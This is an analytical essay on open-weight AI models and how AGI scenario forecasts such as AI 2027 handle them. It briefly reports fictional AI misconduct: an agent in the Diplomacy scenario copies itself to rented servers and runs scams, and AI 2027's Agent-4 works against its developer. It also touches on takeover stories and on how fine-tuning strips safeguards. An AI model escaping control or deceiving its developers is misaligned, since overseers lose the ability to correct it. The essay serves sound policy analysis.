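# Open-weight AI models and fast followers in AGI scenario forecasts

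## Open weights, fast followers and scenario forecasts

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the parameters private and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Recent estimates put open-weight models less than a year behind the strongest closed ones.

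A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI development might go, meant to be plausible in detail and to make claims that readers can check later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), for example, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) and beyond. The writer of a scenario has to decide what freely downloadable models can do at each date, who uses them, and whether anyone still publishes them. A story in which one company has the only powerful AI can focus on what the company does with its lead and who might steal the AI, but if thousands of people have a copy of what that company had six months earlier, the story also needs criminals, small states, hobbyists and defenders.

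### What weights are and what publishing them gives away

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and the finished set holds what the model has learned. Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The resulting file is about 65 gigabytes and fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

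Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without asking the developer. A hospital or a bank can keep its records on its own machines, a benefit that the US telecommunications agency NTIA described in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the example of a vehicle or a rescue drone, which cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

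The holder can also change the model, commonly by fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. A university can use it to teach a model a language that the developer neglected. Changing the model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious user can undo that training, optimise the model for the harmful task instead, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Some users weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety behaviour and standard tests often missed the change.

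The developer sees none of this. Users can also trick closed models with cleverly worded requests (jailbreaks), and some providers offer fine-tuning through their interfaces, but the provider of a closed model can watch and respond. An assessment of an open release therefore has to consider what the model could do after an attacker has modified it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it for biological and cyber misuse with the company's own training tools, and concluded that even then the model stayed below the threshold that OpenAI calls "High" capability. Some protections are harder to remove than refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the filtering may also remove some useful abilities.

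Developers who publish a model's weights usually keep the training data and often part of the code, so users cannot rebuild the model from scratch. OpenAI's model card for the gpt-oss models, for instance, describes their training data only as trillions of tokens (fragments of text) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) concludes that people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it, and so do not become frontier laboratories themselves. This claim is too strong for narrow tasks, where fine-tuning does improve models, but it looks right for advancing general capability, which takes data, staff and experiments on a large scale.

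Downloading a model doesn't provide the computing power to run it. At the precision OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss-120b, a model with a trillion parameters would occupy about 530 gigabytes, so a user would need seven 80-gigabyte chips to hold one copy. Serving millions of customers, or running enough copies to staff a research department, takes a data centre. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain speeds up its research by running 200,000 copies of one model at once, and a hobbyist with the same file could not do anything comparable.

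### Why nobody can recall a release

Platforms that host models for download, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere, and some releases bypass the platforms. The French company Mistral AI, for example, distributed Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that once an open model is out, the company can neither add protections nor "revoke access".

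The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users may stay with the old one, and products that other firms have built on the old version keep its flaws.

A released model is hardest to contain when it is small. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres. Legal tools such as takedown requests work better there, because a court can order a cloud company to stop hosting a model but has no comparable way to remove a file from a private laptop.

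In a scenario forecast, a capability that becomes public remains available at every later date. If a government bans open releases in 2027, the open models released in 2026 will still be in circulation. NTIA therefore judged that restrictions work best on models that nobody has yet released, but it noted that the evidence to justify a restriction may appear only after the release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders, which makes managing them a shared international interest. However, a downloaded model falls further behind the frontier each month, even if its users learn to get more out of it.

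### Open source, closed and stolen models

Press coverage often calls any downloadable model "open source". The terms "open source" and "open weights" differ in what outsiders receive and in what the developer can still do.

| Kind of model | What outsiders hold | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source | Weights, training code and information about the data | Publish a new version |
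| Open-weight | Weights, usually without the data or full code | Publish a new version |
| Closed, sold through an interface | Nothing; they send queries and receive answers | Monitor use, patch, exclude users, withdraw the model |
| Stolen | Weights, in the hands of the thief | Improve security for the next model |

An important difference from open-source software is that an open-weight release lets people modify a model without understanding it. A programmer can read source code, see what it does and correct a line, but nobody can read 117 billion numbers that way. Licences do not reliably separate the categories either. Özcan and her co-authors cite reports that Chinese military users had adapted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it, and they conclude that access to the weights matters more for governance than the licence terms.

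A developer permanently loses control of a model's weights whether they are stolen or published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says theft of closed weights is potentially worse, because closed models are on average more capable and a thief faces none of the reputational or legal pressure that restrains a company. As of December 2025, it reported no known case of weight theft that had been confirmed and publicly documented. A state that steals a model has strong reason to keep it secret, which gives it an advantage over everyone except the developer, while publication gives the weights to everyone, including the developer's other rivals. If a thief posts the weights online, everyone gains access to them, as with publication.

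### Fast followers and the distance they keep

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The public frontier is the best models that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier is the best models that developers have working in-house, whether released or not. In *AI 2027*, the two diverge in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides to keep its newest model, Agent-2, for its own research.

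Lag is the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it appears in an open-weight model. A lag figure is of little use unless the reader knows whether it is measured from the public frontier (the best released models) or the internal frontier (the best models developers have, including unreleased ones). If open models trail the public frontier by four months, and the leading developer works with each new model for six months before releasing it, open models trail the internal frontier by ten months. A near-frontier model is one within about six months of the public frontier.

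A fast follower is a developer that reproduces a leader's capabilities within months, whether by independent research, by imitating published methods, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the standard example of a follower that publishes. In January 2025 it released the weights of R1, a model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on several benchmarks. The fictional DeepCent in *AI 2027* is a follower that does not publish. It is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and the Chinese government gradually moves its work to a secured site.

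A fast follower that keeps its weights private adds one competitor to the race, while one that publishes them makes the model available to everyone, including companies and groups that could never have trained it. Developers choose whether to publish each new model, so they can switch between the two approaches without losing technical ground. Developers that aren't followers can also publish weights. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b while keeping stronger models closed. In OpenAI's own tests, the open model came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models.

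### Why people write scenarios, and what an omission means

Forecasters usually give a probability or a date. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a story because claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and because writing a full account makes writers notice connections they would otherwise miss. They compare the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, discarded the result and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A concrete story can also be proved wrong. The group says that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in August 2021, anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports, but got many other things wrong.

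A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full, because each added event could turn out differently. The group calls *AI 2027* one of many possible futures and thinks progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. Readers learn most from the reasoning that connects the events, which they can test by changing an assumption and working out what else would change.

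Every scenario leaves out nearly everything, and most omissions do no harm. But when a scenario traces who has powerful AI and what they do with it, leaving out a group implies that the group does nothing large enough to alter the course of events. Similarly, leaving a variable out of a statistical model sets its effect to zero. The implied prediction may be correct, because open models might be too weak, too late or too closely policed to matter. But if a scenario never mentions them, a reader can't tell which of these reasons the author believes, or whether the author considered open models at all. Dickson's *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't Include Open Source AI* makes this complaint about the whole genre.

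### Takeoff, progress multipliers and decisive advantage

Scenario writers rely on a few terms to describe how quickly events move and what a lead is worth.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it; a fast takeoff is also known as an intelligence explosion. In the racing version of *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts nine months, from March 2027, when an AI can do the work of the best human programmer, to December, when an AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can do all of AI research, software improvements alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, although bottlenecks such as the time experiments take would slow it.

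The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The multiplier covers only better methods, which account for about half of all AI progress in *AI 2027*. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI help does not speed up. If the multiplier is *m*, overall progress goes about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as normal. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which *AI 2027* rounds to about five. A higher multiplier does not remove the limits of a line of research, but it means they are reached sooner. If people would have exhausted a line of improvement in ten years, a multiplier of 100 exhausts it in 36.5 days.

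A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or dictate terms to every rival. Defence officials in *AI 2027* worry about such an advantage in cyberwarfare, where AI might become so skilled that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

### Three treatments of open weights

Scenarios handle open-weight models in one of three ways. In some, the models stay too far behind to shape events. Leopold Aschenbrenner takes this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and expects the gap to grow. In others, open-weight models close the gap, and a capability becomes public soon after it first appears. Özcan and colleagues saw that pattern in the first half of 2025, when DeepSeek's update to R1 brought it back into range of newly released closed models. The rest leave open-weight models out, as does much writing about AI risk. In *AI Researchers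 and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, Dickson points to an essay of nearly 20,000 words by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that never mentions them. *AI 2027* combines treatments, with an open-weight model matching an older OpenBrain product in early 2026 and no further mention of the subject before the story splits into its two endings.

Which treatment is reasonable depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier and whether developers keep releasing them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026; Alexander puts it at about six. Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, and in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he expected governments to restrict them once AI masters cyberwarfare. Brookings argues that restrictions would hand leadership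 in open models to other countries. If developers do stop publishing weights, capability can still spread through theft, distillation and research secrets that employees take to other companies, so a scenario that ends open release needs an assumption about how much capability would still spread in these ways.

How much open-weight followers matter depends on the speed of takeoff. If open-weight models followed OpenBrain's internal frontier in *AI 2027* at a constant lag of one year, the first open-weight superhuman programmer would appear in March 2028, three months after OpenBrain has superintelligence. With a four-month lag, it would appear in July 2027, a month before OpenBrain's own AI surpasses the best human researchers. If takeoff lasted five years instead of nine months, even the model with the one-year lag would arrive with most of the takeoff still ahead.

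## Scenarios in which open models lag or are missing

Three well-known scenarios give open-weight models little or no role: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025) and *AI 2027* (April 2025). Only the first came out before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Situational Awareness* gives reasons for expecting open models to fall behind, but *AI 2027* does not explain what becomes of them.

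### Aschenbrenner's forecast of divergence

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues at book length that AGI could arrive by 2027. He had worked on Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, dates the release of *Situational Awareness* to 4 June 2024, more than seven months before R1.

Open models come up only briefly. In a passage that Andrew Dickson quotes in his criticism of these scenarios, Aschenbrenner grants that the open models of 2024 are "pretty good". Many companies had good models by then, and he thought the differences between them came mostly from how much money each company had raised and how large its chip clusters were. He predicted "far more divergence" within a couple of years between labs, between countries, and between proprietary and open models. His reasons were that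 almost all progress on frontier algorithms was happening inside the labs, with universities contributing surprisingly little, and that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances.

The argument needs both reasons. If the labs made all the discoveries but published them, anyone with enough chips could apply them. Open developers could learn from universities if the labs kept their discoveries secret but universities were finding the same things. When neither source is available, a developer outside the leading labs has to rediscover each method or do without it. Suppose secret improvements cut the computing power a lab needs to train an equally good model by two-thirds each year. A rival that finds none of them needs three times as much as the lab after one year and nine times as much after two.

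The weak point is the assumption that open developers do not do frontier research themselves. A company that publishes its weights can also employ strong researchers, as DeepSeek does, and other labs' secrecy does not stop them from making their own discoveries.

Dickson thought in 2025 that Aschenbrenner's forecast was already failing, because Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about a year behind the best closed ones. A single estimate cannot show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch's later averages of three to four months support Dickson's view better, and they extend almost to the end of the couple of years that Aschenbrenner had in mind. However, these figures compare only released models, so the gap between open models and the ones that labs keep in-house could still have grown as Aschenbrenner expected.

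### Clymer's takeover story

Clymer's scenario, as its title indicates, describes an AI takeover within two years. According to Dickson, it never mentions open source or open models. He makes a similar claim about *AI 2027* that is wrong, so his claim about Clymer's scenario may be wrong too.

If Dickson is right, the omission probably does less harm here than it would in a forecast of world politics. Clymer's subject is how AI could take control, and a story about that needs few human actors. But if open models ran a year behind, then by the end of the second year anyone could download a model as capable as the best one from the end of the first. Defenders could use such models to look for signs of a takeover, and reckless users could let one act without supervision. Leaving open models out therefore assumes that they would be too weak for either use to matter.

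### The followers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* states how far OpenBrain's rivals trail it at several dates. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that appears to be working against its developer. The committee votes to continue in the race ending and to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The table lists the followers by date.

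| Date in the story | Follower | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other AGI companies | 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain |
| Early 2026 | Several public models, one of them open-weight | Level with or better than Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent | About 6 months behind OpenBrain's best models |
| Late 2026 | Other companies | Seem to be catching up until OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini |
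| February 2027 | DeepCent | Has Agent-2, after Chinese spies steal the weights |
| February 2027 | Russia | Has no notable AGI project; tries to steal Agent-2 and fails |
| July 2027 | Trailing US companies | Approach the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January |
| August to October 2027 | DeepCent | 2 months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | DeepCent | 3 months behind |
| November 2027, slowdown ending | Five trailing US companies | The government effectively shuts down their AGI projects |
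| December 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent | Level with OpenBrain |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | DeepCent | Slightly behind, with a progress multiplier of 150 against 200 |

AI 2027 mentions its open-weight model in only part of one sentence. Several competing public AIs match or exceed Agent-0, "including an open-weights model", and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. The scenario does not name the open model or its developer, or mention any users. The model's only effect is to add to the competition that prompts Agent-1's release.

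The sentence does imply a lag. Agent-0 was OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025. A footnote in *AI 2027* implies that Agent-1 was released about eight months after Agent-0, so the open model took at most eight months to match Agent-0. According to the same footnote, OpenBrain would in practice release models more often, and the scenario omits the smaller releases for brevity. The open model could therefore match Agent-0 and still trail the best product on sale. It was further behind the internal frontier, since OpenBrain had finished training Agent-1 before the end of 2025.

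DeepCent gets much more attention. In a footnote, AI 2027 compares its lag in mid-2026 with that of DeepSeek's R1, which was released a month after OpenAI's o1. AI 2027 argues that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and so had a model about as good as R1 some time before the launch. The footnote uses R1 to judge how far a Chinese company might trail, but does not discuss the fact that anyone could download it.

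In the story, China then begins to fall behind on algorithms because its models are weaker. OpenBrain's better models speed up its research, which produces still better models. Aschenbrenner predicted a similar divergence, but he expected followers to fall behind because they could no longer read about the leaders' methods. In *AI 2027*, a follower could know every published method and still fall behind because its AI gives its researchers less help. The same mechanism would apply to a company that publishes its weights, though less strongly if the company could adopt outsiders' improvements. *AI 2027* does not discuss that possibility.

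In AI 2027, China closes most of the gap through espionage. It steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, and a remaining spy passes on the capabilities and design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. By August, China's DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. AI 2027 predicts that this gap will grow again, because China has lost its last spy and has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. DeepCent's progress multiplier is 10, and OpenBrain's is 25.

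By June 2027, OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. At that speed, a two-month lag amounts to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so DeepCent is probably further behind OpenBrain in capability than it was in 2026, even though it is fewer months behind.

The trailing American companies play a smaller role in AI 2027. The AIs they release in July 2027 approach what OpenBrain had internally in January, which puts them at least six months behind the internal frontier. They ask for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has enough support from the President to block them. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper than its latest model but still far better than anything the other companies offer. AI 2027 does not say whether any of the trailing companies publishes its models' weights.

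The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, explores a closer race in its later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Two fictional American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain, compared with three to nine months in *AI 2027*. The group explains that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and that this would plausibly continue.

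### Where the open models go

No open-weight model appears in the main story of *AI 2027* after early 2026. Some events in the story would remove likely publishers of open weights, though *AI 2027* does not draw this conclusion. A footnote names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as companies with strong AGI projects and explains that the fictional DeepCent stands in for them. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights. From mid-2026 the Chinese government makes the country's AI companies share their findings, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. A secret national project in a race with America would have little reason to publish its weights.

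In the slowdown ending, the American government does something similar. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to end the AGI projects of the five leading companies trailing OpenBrain. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Any of the five that had been publishing weights would presumably stop.

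This is a reasonable account of why near-frontier releases might end in China from about mid-2027 and, in one ending only, in the United States from November 2027. It does not cover smaller American companies or developers in Europe, and nothing it describes could affect models that people have already downloaded.

Neither ending fills these gaps in its main text. The race ending has no open models. By December 2027 the public remembers warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons and mass disinformation as fear-mongering, because none of it happened. That prediction covers everyone with access to AI, including users of open models, and the scenario gives no reason for it at that point. In mid-2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, after a demonstration that it would always refuse malicious requests. Again, these refusals protect people only from misuse of OpenBrain's own model.

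In the slowdown ending, the term "open source" appears once, when activists talk about "UBI and open source" (UBI is universal basic income) during a public backlash caused by news of Agent-4. From August 2028, under a treaty between America and China, factories switch to making chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. This could eventually restrict open models, because the new chips would not run an arbitrary downloaded model. However, the plan does not require the two countries to find every old chip, so a person with older hardware could still run one.

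### Dickson's charge of omission

Dickson wrote in 2025, when OpenAI was preparing its first open release since GPT-2. He admires the three scenarios and credits them with raising public awareness of AI risk. He says he is not against open-source AI in general and does not support regulating it today. But he objects that the scenarios either ignore open models or greatly understate their role, so almost every important effect of AI in them comes from closed models that one or two labs and governments control.

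He argues that this does not match a world that already had DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4, and where major developers were committed to publishing more. He would accept a scenario in which open models are not the main storyline if it explained why they disappear, or how governments manage to regulate them worldwide in a short time, which he thinks would be difficult.

Part of his evidence is mistaken. He counts one use of "open source" in *AI 2027*, the remark about activists, which is correct for the main text. But he also says the scenario does not mention open models at all, which conflicts with the early-2026 sentence about an open-weights model. A search for "open source" would have missed that sentence.

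*AI 2027* could have gained the sentence after Dickson wrote, but this is unlikely. A PDF edition from no later than July 2025 has the same wording, as does the copy that a user called Manuel posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Manuel's copy differs from the current website in other places, for example in how it describes the Department of Defense beginning to contract with OpenBrain. This suggests that it preserves an earlier version and that later revisions left the sentence unchanged.

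The correction does not weaken Dickson's case much, because a single clause about an unnamed model, followed by almost two years of story without another, still counts as downplaying. But it does change what readers can infer about the authors' views. They expected an open-weight model to be fairly close to the public frontier in early 2026, so they cannot have left open models out of the later story because they believed such models were always far behind. They must have expected something to change, or thought that a model at that distance from the frontier would make no difference.

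One of Dickson's three reasons why the omission matters is that open models are hard to make safe even if they lag. *AI 2027* contains an example. Before Agent-3-mini is released in July 2027, an outside tester fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs alarmingly effective instructions for making them. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. *AI 2027* treats the danger as contained because the model resists jailbreaks while it runs on OpenBrain's servers.

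An open-weight model of the same ability would have no such protection. If one matched Agent-3-mini within eight months, the longest lag that the early-2026 sentence allows, it would appear by March 2028. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has a model by February that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, but it does not have superintelligence until April. AI 2027 may assume that open models would be much further behind by then, or that OpenBrain's AI would already be good enough to prevent an attack. Either assumption would answer the objection, but the scenario needed to state it.

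Dickson also points out that open models reach many more kinds of people than closed ones. North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model, but they have armies, hackers and computing power, and could do a lot with a year-old model. This is a gap in *AI 2027*, where Russia plays almost no part in the AI race because the research secrets its spies steal are of little use to a country without a notable AGI project. That is sensible for research secrets, which help only someone who trains models, but Russia could run a published model directly on whatever chips it has.

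Dickson's remaining argument is that a slowdown might make a leading lab less likely to lose control of its AI, but people could misuse weaker models for longer before a superintelligence was available to police them. This argument is weaker against *AI 2027* than he suggests, because the scenario's slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. The public gets a superhuman model around the middle of 2028 in both endings. The argument would be stronger against a plan to pause for several years, during which open models could keep improving unless the pause also covered their developers.

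### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo told Dickson in an online discussion of the post that the team had thought about open models a little but had not talked about them much. He said he was not confident in his view, but guessed that a minor lab might release an open-weight equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model sometime in 2028. He did not think this was guaranteed, given the obvious danger of such a release and everything else that would be happening.

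This guess fits the dates in the story. The trailing American companies approach OpenBrain's January 2027 coder in July 2027. If an open-weight developer needed up to eight more months to match them, it would get there by about March 2028. By then, Kokotajlo argued, large numbers of superintelligent AIs would be at work in the economy and the military, and a year-old model would hardly matter. He acknowledged that this depends on the speed of takeoff. He also expected superintelligent surveillance to discover most terrorist groups that tried to use the model. The slowdown ending does include a superintelligent surveillance system, which mostly limits itself to real crime.

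Dickson asked why the scenario included none of this, and Kokotajlo replied that the team had very limited space. He added that the race ending would realistically involve first strikes on any rival companies and terrorist groups that posed a real threat. He thought that most of them, and probably all, would not pose one, so the subject had not seemed worth including.

Limited space explains why the authors wrote little about open models, but it explains less well why they wrote nothing about them after early 2026. They found room for Russia's failed theft and a 10,000-person protest in Washington. Two sentences could have said that open models were about a year behind and that stronger AIs kept the users of open models in check. The omission of possible first strikes on private companies is also striking, even if the authors thought such strikes improbable, because they would mean that holding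 a downloaded model could make someone a military target.

The reply provides much of what Dickson had asked for, including a rough date for an open-weight release, a reason the release might not happen, and a reason it would do little harm if it did. These points concern 2028, when OpenBrain has superintelligence or is close to it. For 2025 to 2027, Kokotajlo relied on a separate judgement that open models would be too weak to build an engineered virus on their own and that few groups would want one. He encouraged Dickson to write a counter-scenario of about three pages, branching off from *AI 2027* wherever he thought it became unrealistic.

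## Scenarios and plans that give open models a role

Dickson wanted scenario writers to give open models a role or explain what happened to them. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, followed almost the same rule in the scenarios it wrote between August 2024 and April 2025. Where its team did not expect powerful open-weight models, it explained why. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published the scenarios that July in *Advanced AI*. A year later, the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that treats published research and published weights very differently.

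### How the Centre chose its scenarios

The five scenarios differ in whether AI takes over much of AI research and accelerates it, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Progress is gradual in Plateau and Big AI, and fast in Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each scenario has two endings, and the Centre gives none of them a probability.

The team started from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations of answers, and threw out combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. One question is whether anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step, and 10²⁷ is about a hundred times the training compute assumed for GPT-4 in the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations expects such a release to make large-scale misuse far more likely and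 to limit how far ahead any one developer can get.

The team left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. They did not think such futures unlikely, so the amount of harm that open models do in the scenarios is not evidence of how much to expect. None of the nine questions is about how people use open models, and the one about misuse covers whether safeguards work in closed models and in biological design tools.

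Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Most of the structured feedback came in November 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. The Centre later added a new ending to Take-off to reflect strong open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but those late changes did not get another structured round of outside review.

### Plateau

In Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. Europe increases its spending, and one member state's leading company almost matches the American and Chinese frontrunners before the end of 2025. Özcan and colleagues write that Europe builds on open-source gains while American investment stalls. By late 2026 some firms publish older models or small versions that run on phones and laptops. Volunteers adapt them to local languages and to uses that large companies avoid.

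In both endings, FrontierAI, the leading company, gambles in early 2027 on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In A Bright Winter the run brings only modest gains, and AI stocks crash. Open models keep prices low and useful features widely available. Cybercrime rises, but large companies defend themselves with AI, and nobody uses AI to create a new bioweapon.

In Decentralised Mayhem the run succeeds. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods. Four months later OmniAI, an American company known for publishing weights, matches FrontierAI's agent (an AI that carries out long tasks on its own). OmniAI publishes the weights, but because it worries about misuse, it withholds the software that makes the model a reliable agent and adds a new kind of protection against harmful fine-tuning. Volunteers quickly write their own agent software. By December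 2027 a research group has broken the protection without making the model less capable, and uncensored copies spread online.

The hacking that follows is often shallow, but its volume overwhelms retailers, logistics firms and town governments. In 2028, the US, the EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the ban doesn't affect copies already in circulation. Small firms end up paying closed-model companies for protection.

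Developers publish weights in both endings, but the outcomes differ because FrontierAI's run succeeds in one and disappoints in the other, which determines what followers can copy. If the Centre is right, a lag of a few months can be harmless for years and then become dangerous after a single advance at the frontier, so a record of safe releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. The story also depends on OmniAI's protection failing within months. If it had lasted two years, defenders would have had much more time to prepare.

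### Big AI

The Big AI scenario has two versions. In the online version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, OmniAI stops publishing its best models and releases only smaller and older ones, after its new agent performs worse than closed rivals in early 2026 and investors want more revenue. Meanwhile, people use open models to make deepfakes, including some of the American President. The heads of the major AI companies, including OmniAI's, tell the President that publishing weights gives anyone access to powerful tools. Critics accuse them of trying to shut out competitors.

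The United States restricts open models above 10²⁶ FLOP in both endings. In The Agent Economy, the leading companies expect to pass 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027, a hundred times the limit. The Centre assumes that the largest training runs in Big AI initially triple in size each year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes more than four years.

In The Agent Economy, Europe responds by requiring that any model developed with public money be open-weight. A European company, NimbusAI, trains a model that rivals the best American systems on most popular tasks. Open agents remain slightly worse than the American products, but customers dissatisfied with those products can switch. In Silicon Blackmail, the American order stops cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open models. America claims the order applies abroad and threatens tighter limits on chip exports to enforce it.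 With few open models left and little trust in Chinese ones, Europe has no good substitute when American companies threaten to leave.

The Agent Economy is one of the scenarios where open models most clearly help, even though they don't reach the frontier. They only have to be good enough that a customer can leave a supplier. The version of Big AI in *Advanced AI* casts some doubt on how much this matters. Restrictions on open models appear in its summary and assumptions but not in its story, and Europe still becomes dependent on American companies, which control the chips, the cloud services and the products that people already use. The EU weakens its planned rules to keep access to them.

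In the online version, Chinese developers trail by more than a year because they lack advanced chips. Anthropic, an American competitor, also presents the size of this gap as something policy can change. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead after restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power and their distillation of American models. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier.

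### Diplomacy and Arms Race

Governments stop the publication of near-frontier weights in both scenarios. In Diplomacy, they do it for safety. An agent made by FrontierAI copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams. In February 2029, another company warns that one successful jailbreak of its newest model could help terrorists make a bioweapon. America and China then agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Both countries can keep developing stronger models in-house, so the gap between internal and public models grows.

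Özcan and colleagues include a safety argument for access to weights as well as one against it. In the ending called Unstable Pause, the ban prevents academics and foreign safety institutes from studying the most capable models. They have to test their methods on weaker ones, which may not be able to hide what they are doing. Some experts suggest sharing weights with a few trusted scientists, but the American and Chinese governments hesitate because the models could reveal military capabilities.

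In Arms Race, European systems are about nine months behind at first and build on earlier Chinese open models. In the second half of 2026, the Chinese government organises the country's AI companies into a consortium, which stops publishing weights for reasons of military secrecy. China later catches up by stealing models from FrontierAI. Arms Race says what happens to China's open releases, which *AI 2027* leaves readers to guess, but it does not follow what people do with the models they already have.

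### Take-off

Open models have the largest role in Take-off, even though it is the fastest scenario. Several Chinese developers that publish weights are only a few months behind at the end of 2025. By mid-2026 one of them, UnboundAI, trails only the top three American companies. It keeps publishing models but shares less about its data and infrastructure. Europe relies on Chinese open agents and sees less need for a leading company of its own.

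American officials see open models as a security threat but worry that a ban would leave China to supply the rest of the world. As a compromise, FrontierAI offers to publish a strong model based mostly on publicly known methods, which users will have to find their own computing power to run. The model comes out before the end of 2027 and is already five months out of date. AI agents have tripled the pace of research inside FrontierAI by then, so five months is worth about fifteen months of progress at the earlier speed. UnboundAI publishes competing models two days later.

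In a scenario by Özcan and colleagues, FrontierAI sells access to Pantheon, a system that could do nearly any remote office job, in November 2028. Two months later, UnboundAI responds with Sage, a suite of superintelligent agents. UnboundAI keeps the largest version closed but publishes the medium and small ones because it fears that American companies will otherwise dominate the world. By this point, the US government has largely given up hope of a decisive advantage.

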